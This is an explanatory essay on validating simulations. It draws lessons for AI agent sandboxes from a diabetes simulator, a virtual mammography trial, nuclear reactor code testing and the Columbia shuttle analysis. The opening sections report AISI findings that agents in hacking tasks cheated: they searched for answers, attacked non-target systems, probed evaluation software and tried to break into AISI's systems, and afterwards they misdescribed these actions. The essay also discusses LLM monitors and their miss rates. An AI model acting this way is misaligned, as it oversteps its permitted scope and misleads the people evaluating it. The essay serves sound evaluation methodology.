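The tasks measured hacking ability. In each one, the agent had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by analysing programs or exploiting security weaknesses. The rules limited which systems the agent could attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. No agent was instructed to cheat.

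AISI used another language model as a monitor to find cheating in a large number of runs. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss some cases.

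Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some of its runs. Common shortcuts were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a computer that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. Some agents tried several of these in one run. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

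One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the agent persisted until it was running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The security of those systems stopped the agent, and the attempt set off an alert but did no damage. Two of the checks on a sandbox had failed at once, since the task had no solution and the agent could reach the internet.

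Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating. They didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. In those cases the specification may be partly at fault, because a rule that an agent can honestly misread is badly written. But misunderstanding can't explain every case, because in some runs the agent considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In many other runs, the reasoning didn't mention whether the action would be cheating.

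If a hypothetical agent finds 40 flags in 100 tasks but looked up 10 of the answers, a grader that checks only the flags reports a 40% success rate, although the agent showed the skill in only 30% of the tasks. To prevent such errors, AISI has people read the records behind all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Reading the records takes time and doesn't always make a result usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an independent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR.

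For a safety case based on inability, an inflated score errs on the side of caution because it makes the system look more dangerous than it is. Removing the inflation can make the system look safer than it is. If the evaluators count the 10 looked-up answers as failures, they assume that the agent couldn't have found those flags honestly, when it may just have taken the easier way. To find out, they would have to close the shortcut and run those tasks again. If the safety case instead depends on how the agent will behave, deleting the runs with cheating would remove some of the most relevant evidence.

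### Freezing a sandbox

A developer can freeze a sandbox in the NRC's sense by keeping exact copies of the fake servers, the tools, the task instructions and the grader. If the grader is a language model, the copy has to include that model and its instructions, because a supplier's update to the model could change verdicts even if nobody changed the sandbox.

The agent under test will still change from one version to the next. Even if the sandbox stays frozen, some earlier checks may not hold for a new agent, because they tested the sandbox and the old agent together. For example, an old agent's failure to find a way to read the grading software doesn't show that no way exists. AISI warns that more capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to detect and do more damage. A new agent may also write its reasoning in a different style, or write less of it, and a grader that worked on the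 old records may miss things.

So the developer can freeze the sandbox but can't carry over all of its verification. The comparison of tool responses with the specification and the results of the scripted agents remain valid, but the developer has to repeat the search for shortcuts, the isolation test and the measurement of the grader's error rates with each new agent. The NRC's approach to small changes offers a way to limit this work. Its reviewers can accept a subset of the original tests for the part that changed, plus another subset to show that the change hasn't affected anything else.

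When the developer repairs the sandbox to close a shortcut that a new agent found, the old agent's scores still come from the unrepaired version. To claim that the new agent is safer than the old one, the developer should run both in the repaired version. It can't do this if it has withdrawn the old agent without keeping a copy.

Developers could also adopt something like the reporting duty in 10 CFR 50.46. A developer that finds an error in its sandbox after release would estimate how far the error shifts the published result, and report any shift above a threshold set beforehand. If the error is in the grader, the estimate may take little work, because the developer can run the corrected grader on the stored records. An error in a tool takes more work. If the fake backups were impossible to delete, for example, the developer has to repeat the runs, because the stored records can't show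 what the agent would have done after a successful deletion.

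## Calibration and validation: how virtual patients were compared with real ones

A program can pass every verification check and still solve the wrong equations, so engineers also compare its predictions with measurements. This tests the simulation only if its predictions could have disagreed with the measurements. Once the engineers had fitted the braking car's grip to their measured average of 22 metres, the formula was bound to match that average, even if it left out something important. A simulation with many adjustable parameters can match a lot of data in this way.

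### How a well-fitted formula goes wrong

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to fit a simulation without assuming that it is perfect. In its simplest form, their equation is

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the measurement, x stands for the conditions (such as the car's speed), and η is the simulator's output with the fitted parameters θ. The last term, ε, is random measurement noise. The new element is δ, the model discrepancy, which is the error that remains even when the parameters have their best values. (The original equation also multiplies η by a scale factor.)

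Leaving out δ forces the parameters to compensate for the simulation's errors. The braking car, again with invented figures, shows how this can go unnoticed. The engineers assumed a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes engage, then fitted a grip of 0.65. Suppose the true delay is 0.2 seconds and the true grip is 0.51. The formula then overstates the distance the car covers during the delay and understates the distance it covers while braking.

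| Speed | Error in delay distance (metres) | Error in braking distance (metres) | Total error (metres, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 50 km/h | +4.2 | −4.2 | 0 |
| 80 km/h | +6.7 | −10.6 | −4 |

The errors cancel at 50 km/h because the engineers did the fitting at that speed. One error grows with the speed and the other with its square, so they don't cancel at any other speed. At 80 km/h the prediction is four metres too short, as it was on the test track.

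Hot brakes, the earlier explanation, would account for those four metres equally well. A stop from 30 km/h would distinguish the two explanations, which another stop from 80 km/h wouldn't. Brakes barely heat up at 30 km/h, so if heat is the problem, the car should stop in the 9.6 metres the formula predicts. If two errors cancelled, it should stop in 8.6 metres. The engineers can't validate the formula with the same stops they used to correct it, so they need new measurements, perhaps from 100 km/h.

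Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown function. The engineers state beforehand how large it might be and how smoothly it changes with speed, then update that estimate with measurements. This works well between the speeds they have measured, but at 130 km/h, far from any measurement, the estimate mostly reflects what they assumed. They also can't always use the method to distinguish a wrong parameter from a wrong formula. An average of 22 metres fits a grip of 0.65 with no discrepancy, but it also fits a grip of 0.7 with a discrepancy of one metre. To decide between the two, the engineers would have to measure the grip in some other way.

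### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. If the dose is too high, glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Researchers therefore usually tested the algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

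*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the main parts of the simulator. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and two programs that imitate the errors of real glucose sensors and the delay before insulin from a pump reaches the blood. All the virtual patients share the same equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, but each has its own values for 26 parameters. The most important parameters describe insulin sensitivity, or how strongly the body responds to a given amount of insulin.

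The original parameter values came from people without diabetes. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis at Padova, there were 204 of them, and researchers had estimates of glucose flows in their bodies as well as ordinary blood measurements. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the developers kept the variation between individuals as it was in healthy adults but changed some of the averages. For example, they assumed that people with diabetes release more glucose into the blood between meals. They then created the virtual children by raising the average insulin sensitivity of the virtual adults, and the adolescents by lowering it. Kovatchev and colleagues accurately describe the cohort as "based on real individuals' data", but a reader could easily assume that those individuals had diabetes.

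This approach had one advantage. Since the developers hadn't fitted the equations to patients, they could use most patient data for validation. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the cohort with real patients in three ways:

- how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different children and adults;
- the glucose curves of children in a clinical trial;
- the glucose curves of adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

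The simulator also reproduced a known fault of one type of control algorithm, which tends to give too much insulin after a meal and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours later.

Kovatchev and colleagues compared the sensor program's simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. The real sensors were within 10 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) of the true glucose level in 68.5% of readings, the simulated ones in 66.7%, and a statistical test found no significant difference. This doesn't establish that the simulated errors match the real ones, because a test can miss a real difference when there is too little data. The comparison also doesn't account for the order of the errors, although the researchers stress that each error depends partly on the one before. An algorithm that receives five false high readings in a row may give a dangerous dose, while the same five errors spread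 over a day might do no harm.

In April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial of a control algorithm on the basis of simulated tests alone. By June 2009, according to the University of Virginia, researchers had tested the system on 20 patients in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier.

The FDA had good reasons for its decision. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals. The simulator can also run tests that would be unethical on a person. In one test, a faulty pump emptied its reservoir at full speed. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in an insensitive one. The model risk was also limited, because the simulation replaced animal tests and led only to a supervised trial. Kovatchev and colleagues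 call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

### What later versions corrected

Hypoglycaemia is the main danger of an insulin overdose, but Dalla Man and colleagues write that the simulator's 2008 equations didn't describe low glucose well, probably because insulin has a stronger effect once glucose drops below a certain level. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The 2013 version strengthened the effect of insulin at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The developers also lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dl to match their more recent trials, and removed virtual patients whose random parameters made no physiological sense.

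To test the new description of insulin's effect, the developers used data from 32 patients whose glucose had been lowered steadily to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a simplified model to the data above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. This model left out the body's own defence against hypoglycaemia, so they expected it to predict values lower than the real ones, and it did. They hadn't used the predicted data for fitting, but the test was not demanding, since a model that exaggerated insulin's effect would also have predicted values that were too low.

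The FDA accepted both versions for a single meal only. Insulin sensitivity changes over the day in real people, but in these versions the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. Kovatchev and colleagues had nevertheless illustrated the simulator with a three-day simulation with three meals a day. Dalla Man and colleagues warned that the results of such a test "would not be realistic". By then 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 version, and nothing in the software limited them to one meal.

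In 2016, eight years after the FDA accepted the simulator, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli wrote in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* that nobody had yet fitted it to data from people with type 1 diabetes, and they set out to do so. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended its use from a single meal to a single day, including the overnight rise in glucose.

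*Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, a later study by Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, tried to reproduce a whole randomised trial. It tested a method that predicts how patients' glucose would have changed under a different insulin treatment. In one mode of the artificial pancreas, the simulated patients spent 84.89% of the time in the target range and the real patients spent 84.31%. In the other mode, the figures were 76.58% and 77.41%.

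The researchers used an equivalence test, which is stricter than the test of the sensor errors. It assumes that simulation and reality differ by more than a set margin until the data show otherwise. Time in the target range passed, but time below the range failed. Low readings are rare and hard to compare, so the failure doesn't prove that the simulation was wrong. But the evidence was again weakest for hypoglycaemia.

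The simulator's role has widened since 2008. By 2020, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, the FDA accepted it in place of preclinical trials (those done before tests on people) for products including new types of insulin and glucose sensors. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, describes the simulator as the groundwork for nearly two decades of similar simulators.

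### VICTRE: simulating a trial that had already taken place

A mammogram is a flat X-ray image of the breast, in which overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Between 2012 and 2016, a human trial compared the two techniques on a Siemens machine to support the machine's approval. In the trial, 31 radiologists interpreted images from 326 women, each of whom had both kinds of X-ray. FDA scientists later investigated whether a simulation would have produced the same result. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting virtual trial, called VICTRE.

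The software generated 3,000 random virtual breasts, compressed them as a real machine would, and inserted lesions into about two-thirds of them. Half the lesions were masses and half were clusters of microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium. The software then calculated the paths of X-rays through the tissue to a simulated Siemens detector. Computing errors ruled out 14 cases, which left 2,986 virtual patients. Thirty computer "readers" took the place of radiologists and learned to distinguish images with a lesion from images without one.

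During development, the team adjusted the lesions until the readers' performance on mammograms was close to published values. They looked at the tomosynthesis results only after finalizing all the models. The performance on mammograms therefore resulted partly from calibration, while the gain from tomosynthesis was a prediction.

Both trials measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a lesion more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

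| Lesions | Human trial: mammography | Human trial: tomosynthesis | Human trial: change | VICTRE: mammography | VICTRE: tomosynthesis | VICTRE: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| Masses | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Microcalcifications | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |

The overall gains agree well. The standard errors are 0.017 for the human trial and 0.006 for VICTRE, so chance could easily explain the difference. Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would have reached a similar decision from the simulated data.

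For microcalcifications, however, tomosynthesis did worse than mammography in the human trial and better in the simulation. The human result is uncertain because it rests on only 29 calcified lesions, but the two trials' results differ by about 2.3 times their combined standard error. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because both trials found a larger gain for masses than for microcalcifications. They suggest that the virtual patients' microcalcifications may look too sharp because the simulation leaves out patient movement. Yet they write that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" mammography for microcalcifications. The simulation can't support such a firm conclusion if it omits an effect that may have caused the opposite result in real women.

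The overall agreement is also partly due to the mix of lesions. VICTRE had equal numbers of masses and microcalcifications, whereas the human trial had 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. With the human trial's proportions, VICTRE's overall gain would rise from 0.059 to about 0.074, further from the human figure of 0.043. VICTRE overstated the gain for both types of lesion relative to the human trial, but it also had a larger share of microcalcifications, for which the gain was smaller, so the errors partly cancelled. The adjusted figure is still less than two standard errors from the human result, so the two trials don't contradict each other overall.

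Badano and colleagues checked some intermediate results. The simulated radiation dose was within 15% of the dose in the human trial, and the texture of the images changed between the two techniques much as it does in real patients. These checks make it less likely that the overall result was right by accident. But the readers had an easier task than radiologists. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that they knew the exact shape and position of any lesion in advance. All the simulated masses had the same shape and a nominal diameter of 5 millimetres, while about three-quarters of the lesions in the human trial measured 10 millimetres or more.

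### What agreement with a known answer proves

The approval of the Siemens machine rested on the human trial, not on VICTRE, and that trial was already over when the team built the simulation. They did not look at the tomosynthesis results, so they could not tune the models to match them, but they still knew which technique should do better. VICTRE also favoured tomosynthesis in every subgroup, so a simulation biased towards tomosynthesis would have given the same result. To show that the method can identify a bad machine, someone would have to simulate one that had done worse in a human trial.

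Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a case that comes closer to such a test. Researchers used more than 11,000 simple virtual hearts to compare two implantable defibrillators, which give an electric shock when they detect a dangerous heart rhythm. The simulation gave the same result as a real trial that had contradicted its organisers' hypothesis. This agreement is more impressive than VICTRE's because relying on expert expectations would have given the wrong answer. But the real trial had already finished, so this simulation too reproduced a known result.

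Simulated and real results have to agree more closely when the effect being measured is small. Another virtual breast-imaging study, *Virtual Clinical Trials in Medical Imaging System Evaluation and Optimisation*, reported AUC values within 4% of those from a published study with human readers. That is close for a single technique, but the gain in AUC in the Siemens trial was only 0.043. A 4% error that affected only one of the two techniques could hide a gain of that size or create one that didn't exist.

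Even so, Badano and colleagues estimate that VICTRE needed a third of the resources of the human trial and took 1.75 years instead of four. They want virtual trials to complement human ones and make them smaller, and they warn that their results don't automatically apply to other imaging machines.

### Levels of validation

VICTRE compared one population with another. Pathmanathan and colleagues list several other levels at which developers can validate a virtual trial.

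| Level | Example | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device alone | Engineers measure how much energy a metal implant absorbs from a scanner's radio waves in a tank of salty gel, and compare this with the prediction | Whether a body behaves like the gel |
| Individual patient | Researchers fit a heart model to a patient's response to one pattern of electrical pulses, then predict the response to another | Whether the model works for other patients |
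| Device with patient | Researchers predict how a stent graft will sit in a patient's artery, then compare this with data from after the operation | Whether the patient's health will improve |
| Population | Researchers compare 24 virtual hearts with measurements from 17 patients | Whether the individual virtual patients are realistic |
| Link to clinical outcome | Researchers check in new patients whether a given drop in blood flow really means that an aneurysm will close | Whether the simulation predicts the drop correctly |

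Comparing each virtual patient with its real counterpart gives especially strong evidence, because errors in different patients can't cancel out. This requires a virtual copy of each real patient, with enough data to fit the copy and then test it on data not used for fitting. The virtual patients in VICTRE and in the 2008 diabetes simulator had no real counterparts, so their developers had to compare groups.

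The link between a simulation's output and the clinical outcome is often the hardest part to validate. A simulation of an implant may predict a flow or a force, while the FDA wants to know whether patients recover. One virtual trial of a device for brain aneurysms defined success as a fall of more than 35% in the speed of the blood. Aycock and colleagues point out that such a link is often only a hypothesis, so developers need one set of clinical data to establish it and another to test it. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no example of such a link being tested on independent data. VICTRE avoided the problem by measuring how well readers detected lesions, but it couldn't show whether they could tell which lesions were malignant.

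When virtual and real patients don't match, the type of mismatch can point to the cause. Virtual patients often vary less than real ones. A cohort like this lacks unusual patients, so it may help to design a trial but is a poor replacement for one. If virtual patients vary more than real ones, the developers may have drawn each parameter separately and produced combinations that no real person has. This can be acceptable in a safety test that is supposed to include extreme cases. A difference in averages may not come from an error in the simulation, because the averages from two real trials at different hospitals wouldn't match exactly either.

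Even if the averages and the variation match, the relationships between variables may be wrong. Women have smaller hearts than men on average, and their hearts also differ in electrical behaviour. A virtual cohort could have the right ranges of heart sizes and electrical properties but combine them at random. *An open source statistical web application for validation and analysis* (Ohmann, Khorchani and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that compares correlations as well as averages and whole distributions.

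Comparing a virtual cohort with real patients won't reveal that a group is missing if the real data lack it too. Solís-Lemus, Barrows and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the importance of sex and disease-specific anatomy*, note that one widely used set of virtual hearts includes only one woman, and another includes six women out of 20. They built 50 new virtual hearts from scans of 25 women and 25 men, and gave them all the same tissue properties so that only the anatomy differed. The time an electrical signal took to activate the right ventricle differed significantly between the sexes, so a cohort made up mostly of men could match a clinical study of mostly men and still be wrong for women.

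### Tuning a sandbox and testing it

Suppose the bank's records show that an earlier AI agent wrongly deleted files in 2% of its clean-up jobs. The developer runs the same agent in the sandbox and gets a rate of 0.5%. The developer then adds realistic file names, old emails and years of clutter until the rate reaches 2%. The sandbox now looks real and matches the records, but the developer has only calibrated it, not validated it. The same is true if the developer improves the fake servers until the bank's engineers can't tell them from the real ones, because the agent may notice different things than the engineers do.

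To validate the sandbox, the developer has to stop changing it and use it to predict something the developer hasn't seen, such as how often a new agent will delete files or how the old one will handle a different kind of job. The developer writes the prediction down, waits for real use at the bank, and compares the two, as developers do when they check their predictions after a language model's release. If the prediction fails and the developer adjusts the sandbox to match what happened, the next test needs new real cases.

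Errors can cancel in a sandbox too. The 2% might be made up of 1% real deletions and 1% false alarms from the grader, with the real deletions low because the agent is more careful in surroundings that seem artificial. Suppose a new agent deletes files in 6% of real jobs but still only 1% of sandbox jobs. The measured sandbox rate is 2% again, and the developer concludes that nothing has changed. The developer could find the false alarms by reading a sample of the records, and would then know that the old agent's true sandbox rate was only half its rate at the bank.

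The developer can do all this for minor deletions, which are common enough to count, but probably not for wiped backups. The developers of the diabetes simulator were in a similar position, since they could safely induce moderate but not severe hypoglycaemia in volunteers. Their simulator reproduced the moderate cases, but five years later they had to change its equations for low glucose.

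## Applicability: relying on a model outside the conditions in which it was tested

Like the developers of the diabetes simulator, most users of simulation validate their model under conditions they can test. The decision it supports is about conditions they can't test, which is usually why they needed a simulation. Applicability is the extent to which validation under one set of conditions supports use under another.

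Repeating the old tests gives engineers a more precise estimate of the simulation's error under the old conditions, but little information about its error under the new ones. They need some other reason to expect the error to stay small. Nuclear engineers have looked for such reasons longer than anyone else, because they can't break the main pipe of a working reactor to test a simulation.

### Ranking the phenomena

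A pipe break sets off too many physical processes for engineers to study them all in detail, so they begin with a phenomena identification and ranking table. Experts list the processes and rank each one by its effect on the result that matters, such as the peak temperature of the cladding. The ranking applies to one type of accident in one type of plant.

In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) ranked the processes in a large pipe break at a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops. The high-ranked processes included the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and "emergency coolant bypass", in which the emergency water flows around the core and out through the break without cooling it.

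The NRC expects an accurate, thoroughly tested model of each phenomenon ranked as important and tolerates rougher models of the rest. The weakness of this approach is that no one models or tests a process the experts overlook. Tests of a whole system offer some protection, because an overlooked process can still show up in the measurements.

### Testing parts and testing the whole

In a separate-effects test, engineers isolate one process, such as water falling through a narrow gap while steam rises through it. They use the results to check one formula in the program and estimate its error. In an integral test, they reproduce a whole accident in a small replica of a plant to check whether the program also predicts how the processes interact. The NRC asks for both kinds of test, covering the full range of conditions in the accident. It accepts data from real plants mainly as supporting evidence,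 because a plant's instruments seldom record enough detail to test individual formulas.

LOFT (the Loss-of-Fluid Test) and Semiscale, both in Idaho, were two of the best-known integral facilities. LOFT is the test reactor that was nearing completion when Leeper wrote in 1973. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, through which industrialised countries share reactor research, keeps data on both. The figures below combine its entries for LOFT and a later version of Semiscale.

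| | LOFT | Semiscale |
|---|---|---|
| Volume compared with a full-size plant | 1/60 | 1/1,705 |
| Height compared with a full-size plant | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximum power | 50 megawatts | 2 megawatts |
| Heat source | 1,300 nuclear fuel rods | 25 simulated fuel rods |

Neither was an exact miniature of a commercial plant. LOFT was designed to produce the same important phenomena, in the same order and with roughly the same timing and size, according to the conference paper *Loss-of-fluid test (LOFT) facility*.

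### Why an exact miniature would behave differently

A report on scaling by an international group of specialists (OECD/NEA, 2016) uses a leaking water tank to illustrate the difficulty. If engineers build a copy with a quarter of the length, width and height, and scale the hole in the bottom to match, the copy holds 1/64 as much water and its hole has 1/16 of the area. The water leaves at half the speed, because its speed is proportional to the square root of the depth. The outflow is therefore 1/32 of the original, and the copy empties in half the time.

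The engineers can correct the timing by halving the area of the copy's hole, to 1/32 of the original instead of 1/16, but then the hole is too small in proportion to the tank. They have to decide which features to preserve, and a reactor has many more features than a tank.

To make that choice, they use dimensionless groups, which are ratios without units that compare the strength of two effects. For the braking car, one such group is the braking distance divided by the distance covered during the delay:

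N = v / (2·μ·g·t)

At 50 km/h, with a grip of 0.7 and a delay of half a second, N is 2.0. Suppose the engineers test a quarter-size car at half the speed, which should reduce the braking distance to a quarter. If they leave the delay at half a second, N falls to 1.0 and the small car stops in 7 metres. Multiplying by four gives 28 metres for the full-size car, but the correct distance is 21 metres. If they also halve the delay, N returns to 2.0 and the scaled-up distance is correct.

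The mismatch in N is a scaling distortion. Engineers can't avoid distortions in a reactor test facility, because steam and water together produce more groups than any facility can match. They try to match the groups for the highest-ranked phenomena and accept distortions elsewhere. In one study published by the NRC, analysts scaled 127 phenomena and found 75 to be of first-order importance. They counted a distortion as insignificant if the group's value in the test facility was between half and twice its value in the plant. With two exceptions, at least one of three facilities met that standard for every important phenomenon in each phase of the accident.

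The quarter-size car with the uncorrected delay would also just meet the standard, but its scaled-up stopping distance is a third too long. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling*, acknowledge that specialists still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable. The usual measures don't show how a distortion affects the final result.

A distorted test can still be useful. The engineers can put the small car's speed and delay into the braking formula, check that it predicts 7 metres, and then use the same formula for the full-size car. Similarly, reactor engineers simulate the test rig, compare the result with the measurements, and then simulate the plant with the same program. The program accounts for the distortion as long as its equations hold at both sizes.

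### When size changes the result

In Semiscale's early tests, almost all the emergency water bypassed the core, which raised the possibility that the cooling systems of real plants would fail in the same way. But Semiscale was much narrower for its height than a real plant. According to OECD/NEA, its length was 24.1 times its diameter, compared with 4.53 times in LOFT and about 3 times in a commercial plant. A narrow vessel has more hot wall for each litre of water. The walls boiled some of the incoming water, and the rising steam held back the rest. This delayed the water by 10 seconds in Semiscale but by only 0.5 to 1 second in LOFT.

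Boyack and colleagues describe how analysts compared predictions from the computer program TRAC with tests at several scales, from one-fifteenth of full size to a full-size German facility called UPTF. TRAC overestimated how much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs and underestimated it at full size. Engineers with data from only the small rigs would have concluded that TRAC exaggerated the cooling, and would have raised their estimate of the fuel temperature to compensate. With the full-size data, Boyack and colleagues instead lowered that estimate by 34 °F (19 °C) for the period when water refills the core.

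UPTF reproduced only part of the accident, but at full size, so engineers no longer had to extrapolate for that part. Because UPTF was not a nuclear reactor, the tests did not endanger a power station.

Mascari and colleagues conclude that the flow can change its pattern in larger vessels in ways that no extrapolation from smaller ones would predict. Scaling works only while the underlying physics stays the same, and engineers may not know whether the physics has changed until they have tested at the larger size.

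### The CSAU method and Regulatory Guide 1.203

In 1988 the NRC began to allow plant operators to use realistic calculations of a pipe break instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, provided that they also stated the uncertainty. Its researchers and contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to show how. The full account is the NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (1989), but Boyack and colleagues had already set out its 14 steps in three groups:

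- **Steps 1 to 6** determine whether the program suits the task. Engineers specify the accident and the plant, rank the phenomena, freeze the program, and check from its documentation that it has an adequate model of everything ranked highly.
- **Steps 7 to 10** measure how accurate the program is. Engineers choose separate-effects and integral tests, simulate them using the same division into cells as for the plant, and record how the errors change with scale.
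- **Steps 11 to 14** combine these errors with uncertainty about the state of the reactor into a total uncertainty, which engineers need before they can judge whether the plant passes.

Engineers need to decide what is important before looking at the available tests, because otherwise they might rank as important whatever those tests happened to measure. Boyack and colleagues also use results from small integral facilities to build confidence in the program and to check that the full-scale uncertainty looks reasonable, but not as direct evidence about a plant.

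The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards endorsed CSAU in January 1989, but one member, Harold Lewis, thought his colleagues had been too generous. In a comment attached to the committee's *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989), Lewis objected that developers had "matured" the programs by comparing them with experiments, meaning that they had improved the programs until they matched the tests. The remaining disagreement between the programs and the tests is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty in other circumstances.

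One partial answer to Lewis is a blind prediction, which engineers submit before they see the test result. Developers can't tune a program to measurements they haven't seen. The Nuclear Energy Agency has organised such exercises among its member countries since the 1970s, as part of a series called international standard problems. But a successful blind prediction concerns another test rig, so it makes the extrapolation to a plant more plausible, but engineers still have to extrapolate.

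The NRC generalised the approach in Regulatory Guide 1.203, issued in December 2005. The NRC's official notice of its publication, *Regulatory Guide* (2006), explains that the guide covers the accidents and disturbances that a plant's design has to withstand, not just pipe breaks. In step 6 of the guide's 20 steps, developers analyse the scaling and identify which groups have to match. In step 8, they assess the distortions in the integral tests and whether the separate-effects results still hold at plant size. After reactor companies complained about the burden, the NRC added a graded approach that requires less work for small changes to an approved method.

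In its 2013 draft standard for the mPower, a small reactor design, the NRC asked for new tests only where existing knowledge and data were insufficient. This is sensible where old tests cover the same phenomena, but judging whether they do is the hardest part of assessing a new design.

### Nuclear waste and the word "validation"

A reactor accident is over in hours or days, and engineers can reproduce parts of it. But a repository has to contain high-level nuclear waste for many thousands of years, so nobody can wait to compare a model's prediction with the outcome.

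*Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a paper by staff of the NRC and its Swedish counterpart, SKI, accepts that the usual form of validation is impossible over the times and distances involved in waste disposal. Geological data are also so sparse and imprecise that it is hard to distinguish a wrong model from wrong input values. The staff therefore redefine validation as a documented increase in confidence, sufficient for the model to help a regulator decide. How much confidence the developer must establish depends on how far the safety case relies on the model, a factor similar to model influence in the FDA's guidance. The paper is not official guidance, and its approach leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement.

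The evidence can come from laboratory experiments, tests in the rock itself, and natural analogues. At Oklo in Gabon, for example, uranium deposits sustained nuclear fission about two billion years ago, and geologists can measure how far the fission products have since moved. This evidence covers the right length of time, but the rock and groundwater differ from those at a planned repository. As with LOFT and Semiscale, each source resembles the real case in some respects and not in others.

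In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can validate numerical models of natural systems. Such systems are open to water, heat and chemicals from outside, and scientists never know all the inputs. Different models can also match the same observations, and errors within a model can cancel out. Observations can therefore confirm a model, which makes it more credible, but they can't establish that it is true. The three objected to the word "validated" because it implies to the public that a model is reliable when scientists have only found some agreement with observations.

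Oreskes and colleagues disagree with regulators partly about what "validation" means. Scientists can validate a groundwater model in the sense used here, by comparing it with independent measurements, and the American and Swedish staff offer "confidence building" as a synonym. But Oreskes and colleagues are right about extrapolation. Ten years of agreement in one well don't justify assuming agreement over 10,000 years, unless there is a separate reason to believe that the same processes will dominate throughout. A regulator can reasonably approve a repository with less than proof, for example because several independent barriers would each have to fail. Those barriers are a reason to rely less on the model, but they don't make it any better tested.

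### The foam that hit Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage using Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They normally used it for small debris, mainly ice.

The pieces of foam in Crater's test data were no larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres). The engineers analysed a piece of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The accident board later estimated that the real piece was about 400 times as large as those in the tests.

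According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the analysis predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. For the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, it predicted that foam would penetrate the coating at impact angles above 15 degrees. The engineers expected milder tile damage because they considered Crater conservative and it did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. For the panels, they raised the critical angle to 21 degrees, reasoning that foam is light. They concluded that the damage did not threaten the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

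Crater had overestimated the damage from small pieces, and the engineers assumed it would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times as large, though they knew this was outside the test data. The results for small pieces didn't justify that assumption. It needed a test, because a model's error can change direction with scale, as TRAC's did between small and full-size rigs.

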